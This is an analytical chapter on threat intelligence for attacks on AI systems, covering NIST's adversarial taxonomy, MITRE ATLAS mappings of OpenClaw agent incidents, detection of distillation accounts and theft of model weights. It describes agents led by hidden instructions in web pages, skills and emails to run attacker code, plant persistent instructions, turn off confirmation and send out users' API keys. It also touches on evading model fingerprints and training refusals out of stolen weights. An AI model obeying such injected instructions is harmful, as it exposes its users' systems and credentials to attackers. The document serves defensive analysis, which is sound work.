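NIST published the current final edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in March 2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify an attack by answering several questions about it. The twelve accounts can serve as an example if we assume their owner is copying the model's abilities.

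| Question | Main answers | The twelve accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of system is it? | Predictive (it labels or scores things) or generative | Generative |
| When does the attack happen? | In training or after deployment | After deployment |
| What is the attacker's goal? | To break availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy; for generative models, also to enable misuse | To compromise privacy, through model extraction |
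| What can the attacker do? | For example, alter training data, alter the model, alter documents the model will read, or send queries | Send queries |
| What does the attacker know? | Everything about the model (white-box), part of it (grey-box) or almost nothing (black-box) | Almost nothing |

Vassilev and colleagues classify copying a rival's product under "privacy", a term they use broadly for attacks that reveal something about the training data or the model. They use "misuse" narrowly, to mean getting around the restrictions that the owner placed on the model. The taxonomy therefore assigns the same goal to someone who does this to write a crime novel as to someone who does it to commit a crime.

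NIST bases its taxonomy on research literature and conversations with experts, so it can include attacks that have no known victim. The taxonomy doesn't cover groups or campaigns, or put the steps of an attack in order. It is most useful for working out what an attacker would have to control for an attack to work. For instance, a customer with only an API key can't carry out an attack that requires changing the training data.

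NIST published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. The new *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) keeps the classification by stage, goal, ability and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agents and adds an index of attacks, which will make individual attacks easier to cite.

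The draft uses "SI systems" where the 2025 edition had "AI systems" because a September 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Some agencies still use the old term, according to Giella (2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so searches of government documents should include both.

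### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their messaging accounts, files and command line. It became popular quickly in January 2026, and security researchers began to examine its security. MITRE (2026) investigated four of the cases they reported and mapped them to ATLAS.

| Date | How the attacker reached the agent | What happened next |
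| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 January | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet | A researcher read credentials from the configuration file, then used the chat window to make the agent run its "skills" (add-ons), and gained full control of the container it ran in |
| 26 January | A skill on a public registry had a malicious prompt hidden in it | The prompt made the agent run the attacker's code on the user's system |
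| 1 February | The user clicked a link to a malicious page | The page changed the agent's settings, which let the attacker turn off user confirmation, leave the sandbox and run commands on the host |
| 3 February | The agent read a web page with hidden instructions | The agent ran a script that planted lasting instructions and took further orders from a remote server |

The last case, from the security company HiddenLayer, is a good one on which to try the mapping procedure. There are five steps.

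The analyst first identifies the behaviour by writing down what happened in plain words, one action per line, before opening either catalogue. In this case, a web page contained hidden instructions that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model called a tool that could run anything, and the tool ran a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the standing text a model receives before each conversation. The agent then fetched commands from a server.

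To name the tactic for each line, the analyst asks what the action gained the attacker at that moment. The added instructions would let the attacker keep control in later conversations, which is persistence. Fetching commands is command and control.

The analyst picks a sub-technique if the evidence supports one, and otherwise picks the broader technique.

For each label, the analyst records a source, a confidence level and the rival label, if there is one. The confidence level shows how sure the analyst is that the label is right, which is separate from how sure they are that the event took place.

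**Mark what does not fit.** A behaviour without a good label stays on the list in plain words.

A mapping of the HiddenLayer case might come out like this:

| Behaviour | Tactic | Technique | Confidence, and why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent opens a page with hidden instructions | Initial access | Drive-by compromise | Medium: "prompt smuggling" is a close rival |
| Model obeys the instructions | Execution | LLM prompt injection: indirect | High: this is the core of the published demonstration |
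| Model runs a script through its tool | Execution | AI agent tool invocation | High |
| Script plants lasting instructions | Persistence | AI agent context poisoning | Medium: if the script edited a settings file, "modify AI agent configuration" fits better |
| Agent fetches commands from a server | Command and control | Application layer protocol (from ATT&CK) | Medium: depends on how the agent contacted the server |
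| Page imitates control markers | None | None | Does not fit |

MITRE's report gives the same description of OpenClaw's weakness under both drive-by compromise and prompt smuggling, so we can't tell from it which label is right for the first row. The newer "AI service API" label doesn't fit the fetched commands, even though an AI agent is involved, because they came from the attacker's own server. That label suits cases like SesameOp, whose operators hid their commands in traffic to an AI provider.

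In the forged markers row, "indirect prompt injection" is a correct label for the attack, but it applies equally to a page that contains only a polite request to the agent. The two need different fixes, because a developer can strip forged markers out of web pages with a fairly simple program, but nobody has a simple program that recognises persuasion.

### From one mapping to an attack flow

An attack flow is a diagram with arrows from each action to the ones that depended on it. Unlike a list of techniques, it shows which step made the next one possible. MITRE drew the four OpenClaw cases as one graph and looked for recurring techniques, which Sundar (2026) calls chokepoints in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

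A recurring technique is a chokepoint only if the attacker has no route around it. Analysts can test this by deleting the technique from the graph and checking whether any route still leads from the start to the attacker's goal.

If OpenClaw's developers could block every hidden instruction in web pages and skills, the attacks of 26 January and 3 February would fail. This would not stop the researcher at the open control panel, who typed directly into the chat window, or the malicious link, which changed the settings without needing the model to follow an instruction.

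Requiring the agent to ask its user before running any command would interrupt the attacks through the poisoned skill and the web page, at least if the user read the request before approving it. It would help less with the control panel, because the credentials were stored in a file and an intruder at the panel might be able to approve their own requests. It would not stop the link attack, because the attacker could turn off confirmation first.

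Requiring approval for commands works only if an attacker can't change the setting that controls it. MITRE suggests several mitigations for the misuse of tools, including human approval and limits on what an agent may do after reading untrusted text. For changes to the agent's configuration, the February report lists the mitigation as still under investigation. The flow helped identify a fairly specific unsolved problem, which a count of techniques would not have done.

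The four cases are limited evidence because researchers carried them out and they cover only ten days of one product's use. MITRE proposes using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", which is risky, as the journals example shows. It also describes seven new techniques as "unique to OpenClaw", though any agent that reads untrusted text and can run commands would seem to have similar problems. The mapping has at least been useful to the people closest to the software. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* uses the same catalogue to organise threats to the agent, its messaging channels and its marketplace.

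### One attack in three frameworks

Another attack on OpenClaw shows how the frameworks cover different aspects of the same incident. An attacker sends the user a fake email containing instructions for the agent. The agent reads the email and follows the instructions, opening a file of credentials and sending the API keys in it to the attacker. The security vendor Tech Jacks Solutions mapped this to ATT&CK as phishing, use of a command interpreter and unsecured credentials. The table adds the ATLAS and NIST mappings.

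| What happens | ATT&CK | ATLAS | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An email carries instructions to the agent | Phishing | LLM prompt injection: indirect | Indirect prompt injection, after deployment |
| The agent acts on them | Command and scripting interpreter | AI agent tool invocation | No separate step |
| The agent reads the API keys | Unsecured credentials | Credentials from AI agent configuration | Privacy compromise |
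| The agent sends them out | An exfiltration technique that depends on the channel | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Part of the same privacy compromise |
| What the attacker needs | No field for it | No field for it | Control of text the agent will read; no knowledge of the model's internals |

Tech Jacks Solutions says the attack "maps cleanly" to ATT&CK. Each ATT&CK label is defensible, but together they describe an ordinary email fraud. A security manager who saw only that column might train staff to spot suspicious emails, which wouldn't help because no member of staff was deceived. ATLAS makes it clear that the attacker deceived the agent. NIST's classification shows how little the attacker needed, but an investigator couldn't reconstruct the order of events from it.

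The three columns would be the same whether the sender was a researcher testing a friend's agent, a criminal who sells stolen API keys, or a spy looking for a way into the user's cloud storage, because a tactic is only the immediate goal of one action and NIST's goals are technical. They would also be the same if the keys had expired. With a working key, the criminal's buyers could run a model on the victim's account. The victim would pay for that use, and if the buyers misused the model, the provider would suspect the victim. An analyst has to add the intent and the operational effect by hand. Two more lines are enough, one for what the sender probably wanted, with a stated confidence, and one for what has happened with the keys since.

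ATT&CK mappings also show little about the speed of an attack. On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about tools that use AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) reports that these tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more routes, without changing their tactics, techniques or procedures. A team that compared ATT&CK mappings from before and after attackers adopted the tools would see little difference, even if one person could now do in an afternoon what had taken ten people a week.

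Anthropic came to a related view after mapping a year of attacks in which people used AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question judging how dangerous an attacker is by technical sophistication or the number of techniques used. An AI model can supply both, so a long list of techniques no longer suggests a large or skilled team. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* concludes that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. This is compatible with CISA's alert, because the labels remain correct but leave out the pace of the attack and how much of the work a person directed. Both are worth recording beside the mapping when the logs show them.

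### Common mapping errors

Analysts often label steps that they only assume happened. For example, someone logs in with a valid password during an attack and the analyst records "credential theft", although an employee may have sold the password or used it on the attacker's behalf. At an AI company, this mistake can lead investigators to pursue the wrong person. Analysts can avoid it by labeling only the steps they have evidence for and marking the rest as unknown.

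A similar mistake is to map what a tool could do rather than what happened in the attack. If an agent had permission to delete files but no files were deleted, "data destruction" belongs in a list of possible consequences, not in the account of the attack. This mistake is easy to make with OpenClaw, because a single agent may have the user's credentials, files and network access.

Outdated identifiers can also cause errors. Version 19 of ATT&CK withdrew the technique "impair defences" (T1562) and moved its contents to new identifiers. MITRE published a conversion file, but a team that doesn't use it may count the same behaviour under both its old and new identifiers, or wrongly conclude that attackers stopped using it in April 2026, when the identifiers changed.

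When no entry fits a behaviour, an analyst may force it into the closest one instead of recording a gap. Before ATT&CK had an entry for prompt injection, analysts who used only that catalogue had to label it as something else, and phishing was a plausible choice. Forced labels hide the cases that would show MITRE where an entry is missing. This matters when classifying the actions of paying customers who copy a model, because a 2026 government advisory found that ATLAS had no entries for some of their behaviours.

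### What never reaches the catalogues

MITRE can record only what someone has noticed and been willing to publish. In the copy reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's entry for APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, cites sources including FireEye, SecureWorks, Symantec and the US government. Those organisations see the networks of their own customers and agencies. A group that attacks people who don't hire such companies will have a thin entry or none, however active it is.

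AI entries have even fewer sources. The entry for the Claude Code campaign cites two documents, both published by Anthropic. Anthropic was well placed to know what its own model did, but no other company has the same logs to check its account against. If a developer finds something similar and doesn't disclose it, the catalogue won't include it. Victims of weight theft have a reason to stay silent, since an announcement could alarm investors and let other thieves know that it can be done.

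Some of the recorded attacks are the work of researchers, which introduces its own bias. *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, an attack flow file for the February case, lists as its "actor" HiddenLayer, a company that found the weakness in order to report it. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, has a similar case, marked as an exercise, in which researchers at Cato Networks attacked an AI system through a support desk. Researchers choose targets that are new, popular and legal to test, and security vendors gain when the attacks they defend against become well known. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the number of agent techniques in ATLAS has risen partly because many capable people are looking for them, so the rise is not a measure of crime.

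NIST relies on research literature, so it doesn't need victims to disclose attacks. However, this favours attacks that make good machine learning papers over methods such as bribing an engineer.

When a technique has no recorded cases, an analyst should write "no public report" rather than "does not happen". A developer can also map its own incidents, including unannounced ones, and compare them with the public catalogue. MITRE runs a database for sharing AI incidents and asks organisations to report to it. How representative ATLAS becomes will depend a good deal on whether the large developers report their incidents.

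## Collecting indicators, matching them and naming the actor

Before an analyst can label an attack on a model, someone has to notice its traces and connect them. Attacks on AI models leave some of the same traces as attacks on office networks, but they also leave traces in training data, model files and customers' prompts that ordinary security software doesn't look for.

### Indicators along the AI supply chain

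*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the telecoms company Orange, sets out how threat intelligence would have to change to cover AI. It describes classical threat intelligence as tracking networks, servers and software, along with flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Intelligence for AI also has to track training data, weights, model designs and APIs, and it has to cover different weaknesses. An attacker might poison the data before the model exists, or hide a backdoor in the model that only a secret trigger activates.

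The old indicators are still useful, because someone distilling a model needs accounts and addresses, and someone stealing weights usually has to break into a server.

According to its abstract, the paper gives concrete indicators for each phase of the AI supply chain, but the body contains only a few and doesn't arrange them by phase. The table below arranges them by phase and adds others that follow from the attacks.

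| Stage | What an attacker might do | Possible indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering data | Plant poisoned examples | Unusual patterns in a dataset, such as many documents that share one rare phrase |
| Training | Alter a script or a software library | A script that differs from the approved version |
| Bringing in outside models | Publish a model file that runs hidden code | The file's hash, its repository, the address the code contacts |
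| Storing weights | Copy or replace them | A changed hash, or a large transfer to an unfamiliar machine |
| Serving customers | Copy the model's abilities, or misuse it | Accounts that share payment details, hours or prompts |

The best-documented indicators concern models from outside the company. Krawczyk and colleagues list four malicious files from two repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The list comes from an investigation by the security company ReversingLabs, which also found an internet address linked to the files. Two of the files are in pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as someone loads it. An engineer who tries out such a model at work may let an intruder into the network that holds the company's own weights.

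The paper also lists "suspicious model weights" as an indicator but doesn't explain what they look like. It leaves that, along with testing the new indicators in practice, to future research.

### What the public databases hold

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open collection of weaknesses in AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports of specific cases: five from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. One of the 2025 reports describes a flaw that involves no attacker, in which a model judges the mood of a sentence differently depending on which country the sentence mentions.

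The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. They include incidents that involved no attack, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a face recognition system contributing to a wrongful arrest. The field for an attacker's intent is optional and contributors fill it in inconsistently, so an analyst can't simply filter for hostile acts. The core fields cover what happened, when, who ran the system and who was harmed, but not file hashes or network addresses, so a security team could load little of the data into its software.

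The size of a collection of attack prompts is a poor guide to its quality. HackAPrompt contains 602,000 samples but has no labels to separate attacks from harmless text. The security company HiddenLayer advises against using it, while one of the sets it recommends has 5,000 samples.

Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable sources. That rating seems right for learning what has gone wrong elsewhere. But to catch an attack in progress, a developer depends mainly on its own logs and on what other providers disclose in their threat reports.

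### Matching a new artefact to a known one

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Security teams keep lists of the hashes of malicious files and check new files against them. The slightest change to a file produces an unrelated hash. Under SHA-1, the function used for the hashes in ReversingLabs' list, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 2fd4e1c6. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a hash that begins de9f2c7f.

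A model file's hash also changes if someone alters a single weight in its last decimal place, adds a comment to the file's description, saves the model in another format or stores each weight with fewer digits. The model still behaves almost exactly as before, but its new hash isn't on anybody's list. The lack of a match is therefore very weak evidence that the model is new, though a match is strong evidence that the file is a known one.

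Fuzzy hashing can match files despite small edits. Roughly, it summarises many small parts of each file and measures how much two summaries have in common. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting two such methods from malware analysis, TLSH and LZJD, to AI. They work well when an attacker changes only a few parts of a program. Model files are harder to match because even a short round of extra training can slightly change most of the weights, leaving few stretches of the file unchanged.

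Another option is deep hashing, in which a neural network learns to turn the features of an item, such as a model's weights or design, into a string of bits, so that similar items get similar strings. The analyst then counts the positions at which two strings differ, a number called the Hamming distance. A toy version uses models with eight weights and, instead of a learned rule, writes 1 for each positive weight and 0 for each negative one.

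| Model | Weights | Fingerprint | Distance from the known bad model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known bad model | 0.31, −0.12, 0.07, −0.44, 0.25, 0.02, −0.18, 0.53 | 10101101 | 0 |
| The same model after light retraining | 0.30, −0.13, 0.08, −0.43, 0.26, −0.01, −0.18, 0.52 | 10101001 | 1 |
| An unrelated model | −0.22, −0.05, 0.41, 0.16, −0.37, 0.09, 0.28, −0.14 | 00110110 | 5 |

Retraining changed seven of the eight weights but only one bit of the fingerprint. Two unrelated models would differ in about four bits by chance, so practical fingerprints are much longer than eight bits.

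Someone who knows the method can evade this fingerprint by reordering the neurons inside the model and moving the connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places, so the fingerprint changes. The analyst then has to compare how the two models behave.

Prompts need a different kind of comparison because two prompts can ask for the same thing with almost no words in common, as in "Prove that the square root of two is irrational" and "Show me why √2 can't be a fraction". Analysts can instead compare the prompts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. For lists of only two numbers,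 (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

All these methods measure similarity, which is weak evidence of hostility. Thousands of harmless models are similar because they descend from the same few public ones. Harmless customers can also send similar queries; many students, for example, ask about the square root of two. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the main difficulty as balancing speed against accuracy. They report no tests of these methods on AI models, so it is unknown how often the methods would wrongly flag a file or customer.

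### The Pyramid of Pain

Some indicators stop working the day after a provider acts on them, because the attacker changes them with almost no effort. In *The Pyramid of Pain*, the security analyst David Bianco (2014) ranked indicators by how hard they are for attackers to change. He was complaining about a habit of giving defenders every available fact regardless of its value. From bottom to top, the levels are file hashes, internet addresses, domain names, traces left on machines and networks, tools, and finally tactics, techniques and procedures. Rydzynski and Demboski point out in *Summiting the Pyramid of Pain by sharing TTP detections in real time* that attackers can easily change the bottom three. According to Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) in *Summiting the Pyramid*, the higher the level at which a defender can detect attackers, the harder it is for them to escape detection.

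Bianco had network intrusions in mind. For customers of an AI service, a reasonable version, with the cheapest indicator first, looks like this:

| Indicator | What the actor must do to change it |
| --- | --- |
| Internet address | Rent another server, which takes minutes |
| Account | Register again with a new email address and perhaps a new phone number |
| Prompt wording | Have a model reword the whole list |
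| Payment details | Find new cards, or a reseller who will pay; harder if the provider checks identities |
| Working habits | Rebuild the collection software and accept slower or less reliable results |

Prompt wording would have ranked higher a few years ago, when somebody had to rewrite each prompt by hand. The subject of the prompts is harder to change, because an actor who wants worked solutions in mathematics has to ask for them. The order also depends on the provider. If it accepts any prepaid card, payment details are almost as easy to replace as an address.

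The twelve accounts introduced earlier all send the same few questions with known answers twice a day, and when one account is suspended, the owner moves its work to the others. The owner uses the questions to detect whether the provider has begun to degrade its answers, and moves the work to avoid losing a share of the data with every suspension. Dropping either habit would make the collection worse, so both are good indicators to watch.

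An unsigned set of notes, also titled *Pyramid of Pain*, adds a seventh level for the adversary's goals. An actor can hardly change its goals without giving up the operation, but goals don't appear in logs, so the analyst has to infer them from the levels below.

Some honest customers have the same habits. A detector that looks for these habits will flag some of those customers, possibly thousands of them on a large service.

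### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Of the 1,000 hostile accounts, it flags 950.
- Of the 999,000 innocent accounts, it flags 9,990.
- That makes 10,940 flagged accounts, and 950 of them, or 8.7%, are hostile.

More than nine in ten flagged customers have done nothing wrong, because hostile accounts are so rare that even a 1% error rate among other customers produces most of the flags. The detector is still useful, since a flagged account is about 87 times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random. But reviewing every flagged account for fifteen minutes would take more than 2,700 hours.

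Catching more of the hostile accounts hardly helps. If the detector found all 1,000, the hostile share of alerts would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The provider also doesn't know how many hostile accounts it has. If it had 100 instead of 1,000, the hostile share would be below 1%, but the number of alerts would be almost the same.

A second signal can remove most of the false positives. Suppose 80% of the flagged hostile accounts share a payment card with another flagged account, but only 2% of the flagged innocent ones do. Keeping only the accounts with a shared card leaves 760 hostile and about 200 innocent accounts, so 79% are hostile, but it also drops 190 hostile accounts. The improvement depends on the two signals being reasonably independent. A reseller with a dozen honest clients might trigger both for the same reason, in which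 case the second signal adds little.

Large collectors also spread their requests across many accounts. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a US Senate bill from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, says that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole operation. Few providers would find that number remarkable in a single customer, so they have to judge the accounts in groups.

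### Grouping events with the Diamond Model

Intrusion analysts have a standard method for building such groups. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) takes the event as its basic unit. In every event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four features form the corners of a diamond, and the links between them form its edges. The paper defines "intrusion" as any malicious activity against computer systems, so the model can describe an adversary who is a paying customer, which the kill chain can't.

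Each event also has details such as its time, phase and result, and the resources it needed. Analysts rarely know everything at the start, and they can use the blanks to decide what to look for next.

Here are four invented events in the case of the twelve accounts:

| Event | Infrastructure | Capability | Victim | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday: an account requests worked solutions | Card A, server 1 | Collection script with daily test questions | Provider X | Unknown |
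| Tuesday: another account takes over after a suspension | Card B, server 1 | The same script and test questions | Provider X | Unknown |
| Wednesday: a new account requests worked solutions | A prepaid card, server 2 | A script with the same test questions, word for word | Provider Y | Unknown |
| Thursday: an account asks for help with essays | Card C, server 1 | Ordinary typing in a browser | Provider X | Unknown |

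The analyst starts with one event and "pivots", using a known feature to find other events that share it. The analyst can get from Monday's account to Tuesday's through the server, and then to Wednesday's, which has no infrastructure in common with the others, through the test questions. Caltagirone and colleagues call a series of events by one adversary against one victim an activity thread. The events at X form one thread, and the event at Y begins another. Because the threads share a distinctive capability, the analyst can provisionally treat them as one campaign.

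Thursday's account should be left out of the campaign even though they share a server, because hundreds of unrelated customers may rent space on the same one. Two strangers are much less likely to write the same test questions word for word. It helps to decide how much each kind of link counts before grouping anything. How hard a feature is to change isn't a perfect guide to how much it should count. An actor can reword test questions in a minute, but until they do, an exact match is strong evidence.

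The model won't find Wednesday's event for an analyst at X, because only Y has that log.

### Attribution and confidence

Naming the actor usually requires several judgements, each depending on the one before. For the twelve accounts, an analyst might judge that one operator controls them all, that the operator is a particular company, that the company trains a model on the answers, and that its government knows. If each judgement is 80% likely to be true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A report should give each claim its own confidence level, because a single level for the whole story hides this.

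Caltagirone and colleagues attach a confidence value to every feature of an event but deliberately leave the scale undefined. They suggest the value might combine the analyst's confidence in a conclusion with the accuracy of the data behind it. Intelligence agencies commonly use three levels. High confidence means good evidence from several independent sources agrees, moderate means the evidence is credible but thin, and low means it is fragmentary or doubtful.

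Confidence is separate from likelihood, which is how probable the claim itself is. An analyst can think something probable on poor evidence and should report both. For the twelve accounts, a careful statement might read like this:

> One operator almost certainly controls the accounts (high confidence, because payment records, timing and test questions agree). The operator is probably a rival developer (low confidence, because this rests mainly on the subject of the questions).

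Governments also grade their claims by certainty. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) state without qualification that six named companies extracted data from American models, but add that they did so "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered the extraction, and "likely" conventionally means a chance of 55% to 80% in US intelligence writing.

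Resellers make attribution harder. If a collector buys access through a proxy that serves many customers, the payment details and addresses lead to the proxy's owner. An analyst who stops there may accuse a middleman who doesn't know what the collector is using the model's answers for.

### Formats for sharing

Two open standards let security teams exchange findings automatically. STIX is a machine-readable format for threat intelligence, and TAXII is a protocol for sending it between computers. A company might publish a collection on a TAXII server, and its partners' software would fetch new entries every hour.

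STIX has standard objects for threat actors, campaigns, infrastructure, tools, files and user accounts, as well as for the relationships between them, and an optional confidence score from 0 to 100. The four corners of the Diamond Model map onto STIX quite well. Caltagirone and colleagues argued against sharing flat lists of indicators because they lose the connections between the actor, the tools and the victims. STIX can keep those connections, though a team can still use it to send a bare list of addresses.

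STIX covers AI only partly. It can describe a malicious model file by name and hash, like any other file, and a customer's account with the user account object. But version 2.1, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2021, has no standard object for a prompt, a training dataset or a set of weights. A team can define extensions, but a partner's software won't be able to process them unless both sides agree on the definitions. STIX patterns can express that one event followed another within an hour, but not easily that twelve accounts are working through a single list of problems. An analyst would probably have to write that in a notes field for a person to read. TAXII adds no limits of its own, since it delivers whatever the sender has recorded.

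### Who shares with whom

MITRE's AI incident sharing scheme anonymises the reports it receives and shares them with a trusted group of members. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to admit an incident, but it also removes details an analyst would need to link two attacks.

The companies with the most relevant logs share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses of shared information, all for safety and security, such as improving detection and profiling threat actors. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and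 collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much members share or how quickly.

In April 2026 Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about Chinese distillation through the Forum. If providers X and Y were both members, they might discover this way that they had the same customer. This wouldn't work if Y were a start-up. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) says that in August 2026 the Forum's members included no small companies and didn't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, though the Forum plans a trial with non-members.

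The US government has planned a broader information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, for AI. Many industries already have an ISAC, which gathers reports of attacks from members and passes on warnings. The White House called for the AI centre in July 2025. Seven months later, a senior official at CISA described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres could do the job. In October 2025, a private association opened a body with the same name, AI-ISAC, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to the International Association of Certified ISAOs' *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches,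 Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

Other federal groups have appeared since. One brings AI developers together with hospitals, banks and energy companies to share software flaws that AI has found (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In November, a White House task force on AI discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information and ways to encourage operators of essential services to report AI-powered attacks. It had not adopted any rules, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) found that CISA, which already runs much of the government's information sharing with industry, was missing from public discussion of the task force.

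### Privacy, antitrust and secrecy

Prompts can contain medical details, business plans or unpublished code, so a provider can't share them as they are with a competitor. One proposal is to share hashes of prompts instead. Hashes would match the test questions in the example, which the accounts repeat word for word, but not the worked solutions once the collector reworded them. Embeddings would catch rewording, but they reveal more about the text. Hashing also protects short, predictable text poorly, because someone who receives the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number until one matches.

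Antitrust law is the obstacle AI companies mention most. Competitors who agree on how to treat certain customers may appear to be running a boycott. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that its members had been careful even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. In his written evidence for the same hearing, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

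A similar worry held back the sharing of ordinary cyber intelligence until Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators". The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Just Security argues that it doesn't cover current AI risks. An address used in a break-in at an AI company would presumably still qualify as an indicator, but it is much less clear whether a paying customer's habits would. The bill that Schiff and Senator Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would protect good-faith cooperation on listed AI risks, including theft and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies would have to prove that they acted only for that purpose.

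It is hard to judge how much antitrust law holds the companies back. The evidence comes largely from the companies themselves and from off-the-record conversations, and the Just Security article was written by members of an institute that advised on the bill. They accept that rivalry between the companies may also play a part. Changing the law wouldn't remove that rivalry.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy. If X tells Y which habit gave the twelve accounts away and the information leaks, the collector will know what to change. A company that reports an attack to the government may also worry that a journalist will obtain the report. Meserole asked Congress for clarity on this too. The Forum warns against designs in which sharing a finding triggers a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less.

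## Assessing theft of model weights by intrusion

Theft of weights is the threat to AI models that most resembles ordinary espionage. An outsider breaks into a network, or an employee abuses a position of trust, and copies a file. The file is unusually large, and once it is stolen, the developer can't cancel it the way a bank cancels a stolen card.

### What the thief gains

Most of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it. RAND's 2024 study of weight security cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The study estimated that running a finished model then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. For the price of training GPT-4, a thief could therefore have generated more than 11 trillion words with a stolen copy.

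The thief also has to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. This is a small obstacle, since someone might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Stolen weights come without the filters that screen requests, because those run on the developer's servers. The weights do include the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can train it out with far less data and computing than the original training took.

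Having the weights also makes it easier to attack the developer's copy of the model. A customer who wants to get past the model's safeguards has to find a working prompt by trial and error. Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would shift the answer, find a prompt that works, and only then use it on the developer's service. The service's filters may still catch it. An analyst should count this effect even if the likely thief already has a good model.

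### RAND's 38 attack vectors

RAND tried to list every realistic way to gain access to model weights. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The team listed an attack vector if it found a real case of someone using it against any digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had been used in secret.

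| Category | Vectors | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner hasn't patched, or a zero-day |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving an employee; guessing passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a spare copy of the weights with weaker protection |
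| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run code; copying the model through its outputs |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from equipment; wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacking a vendor that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

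The team drew on ATT&CK and ATLAS but didn't organise the list around them, because it wanted to focus on weights and keep the text readable for people outside the security industry. ATT&CK would also have fit poorly because it barely covers attacks by armed men.

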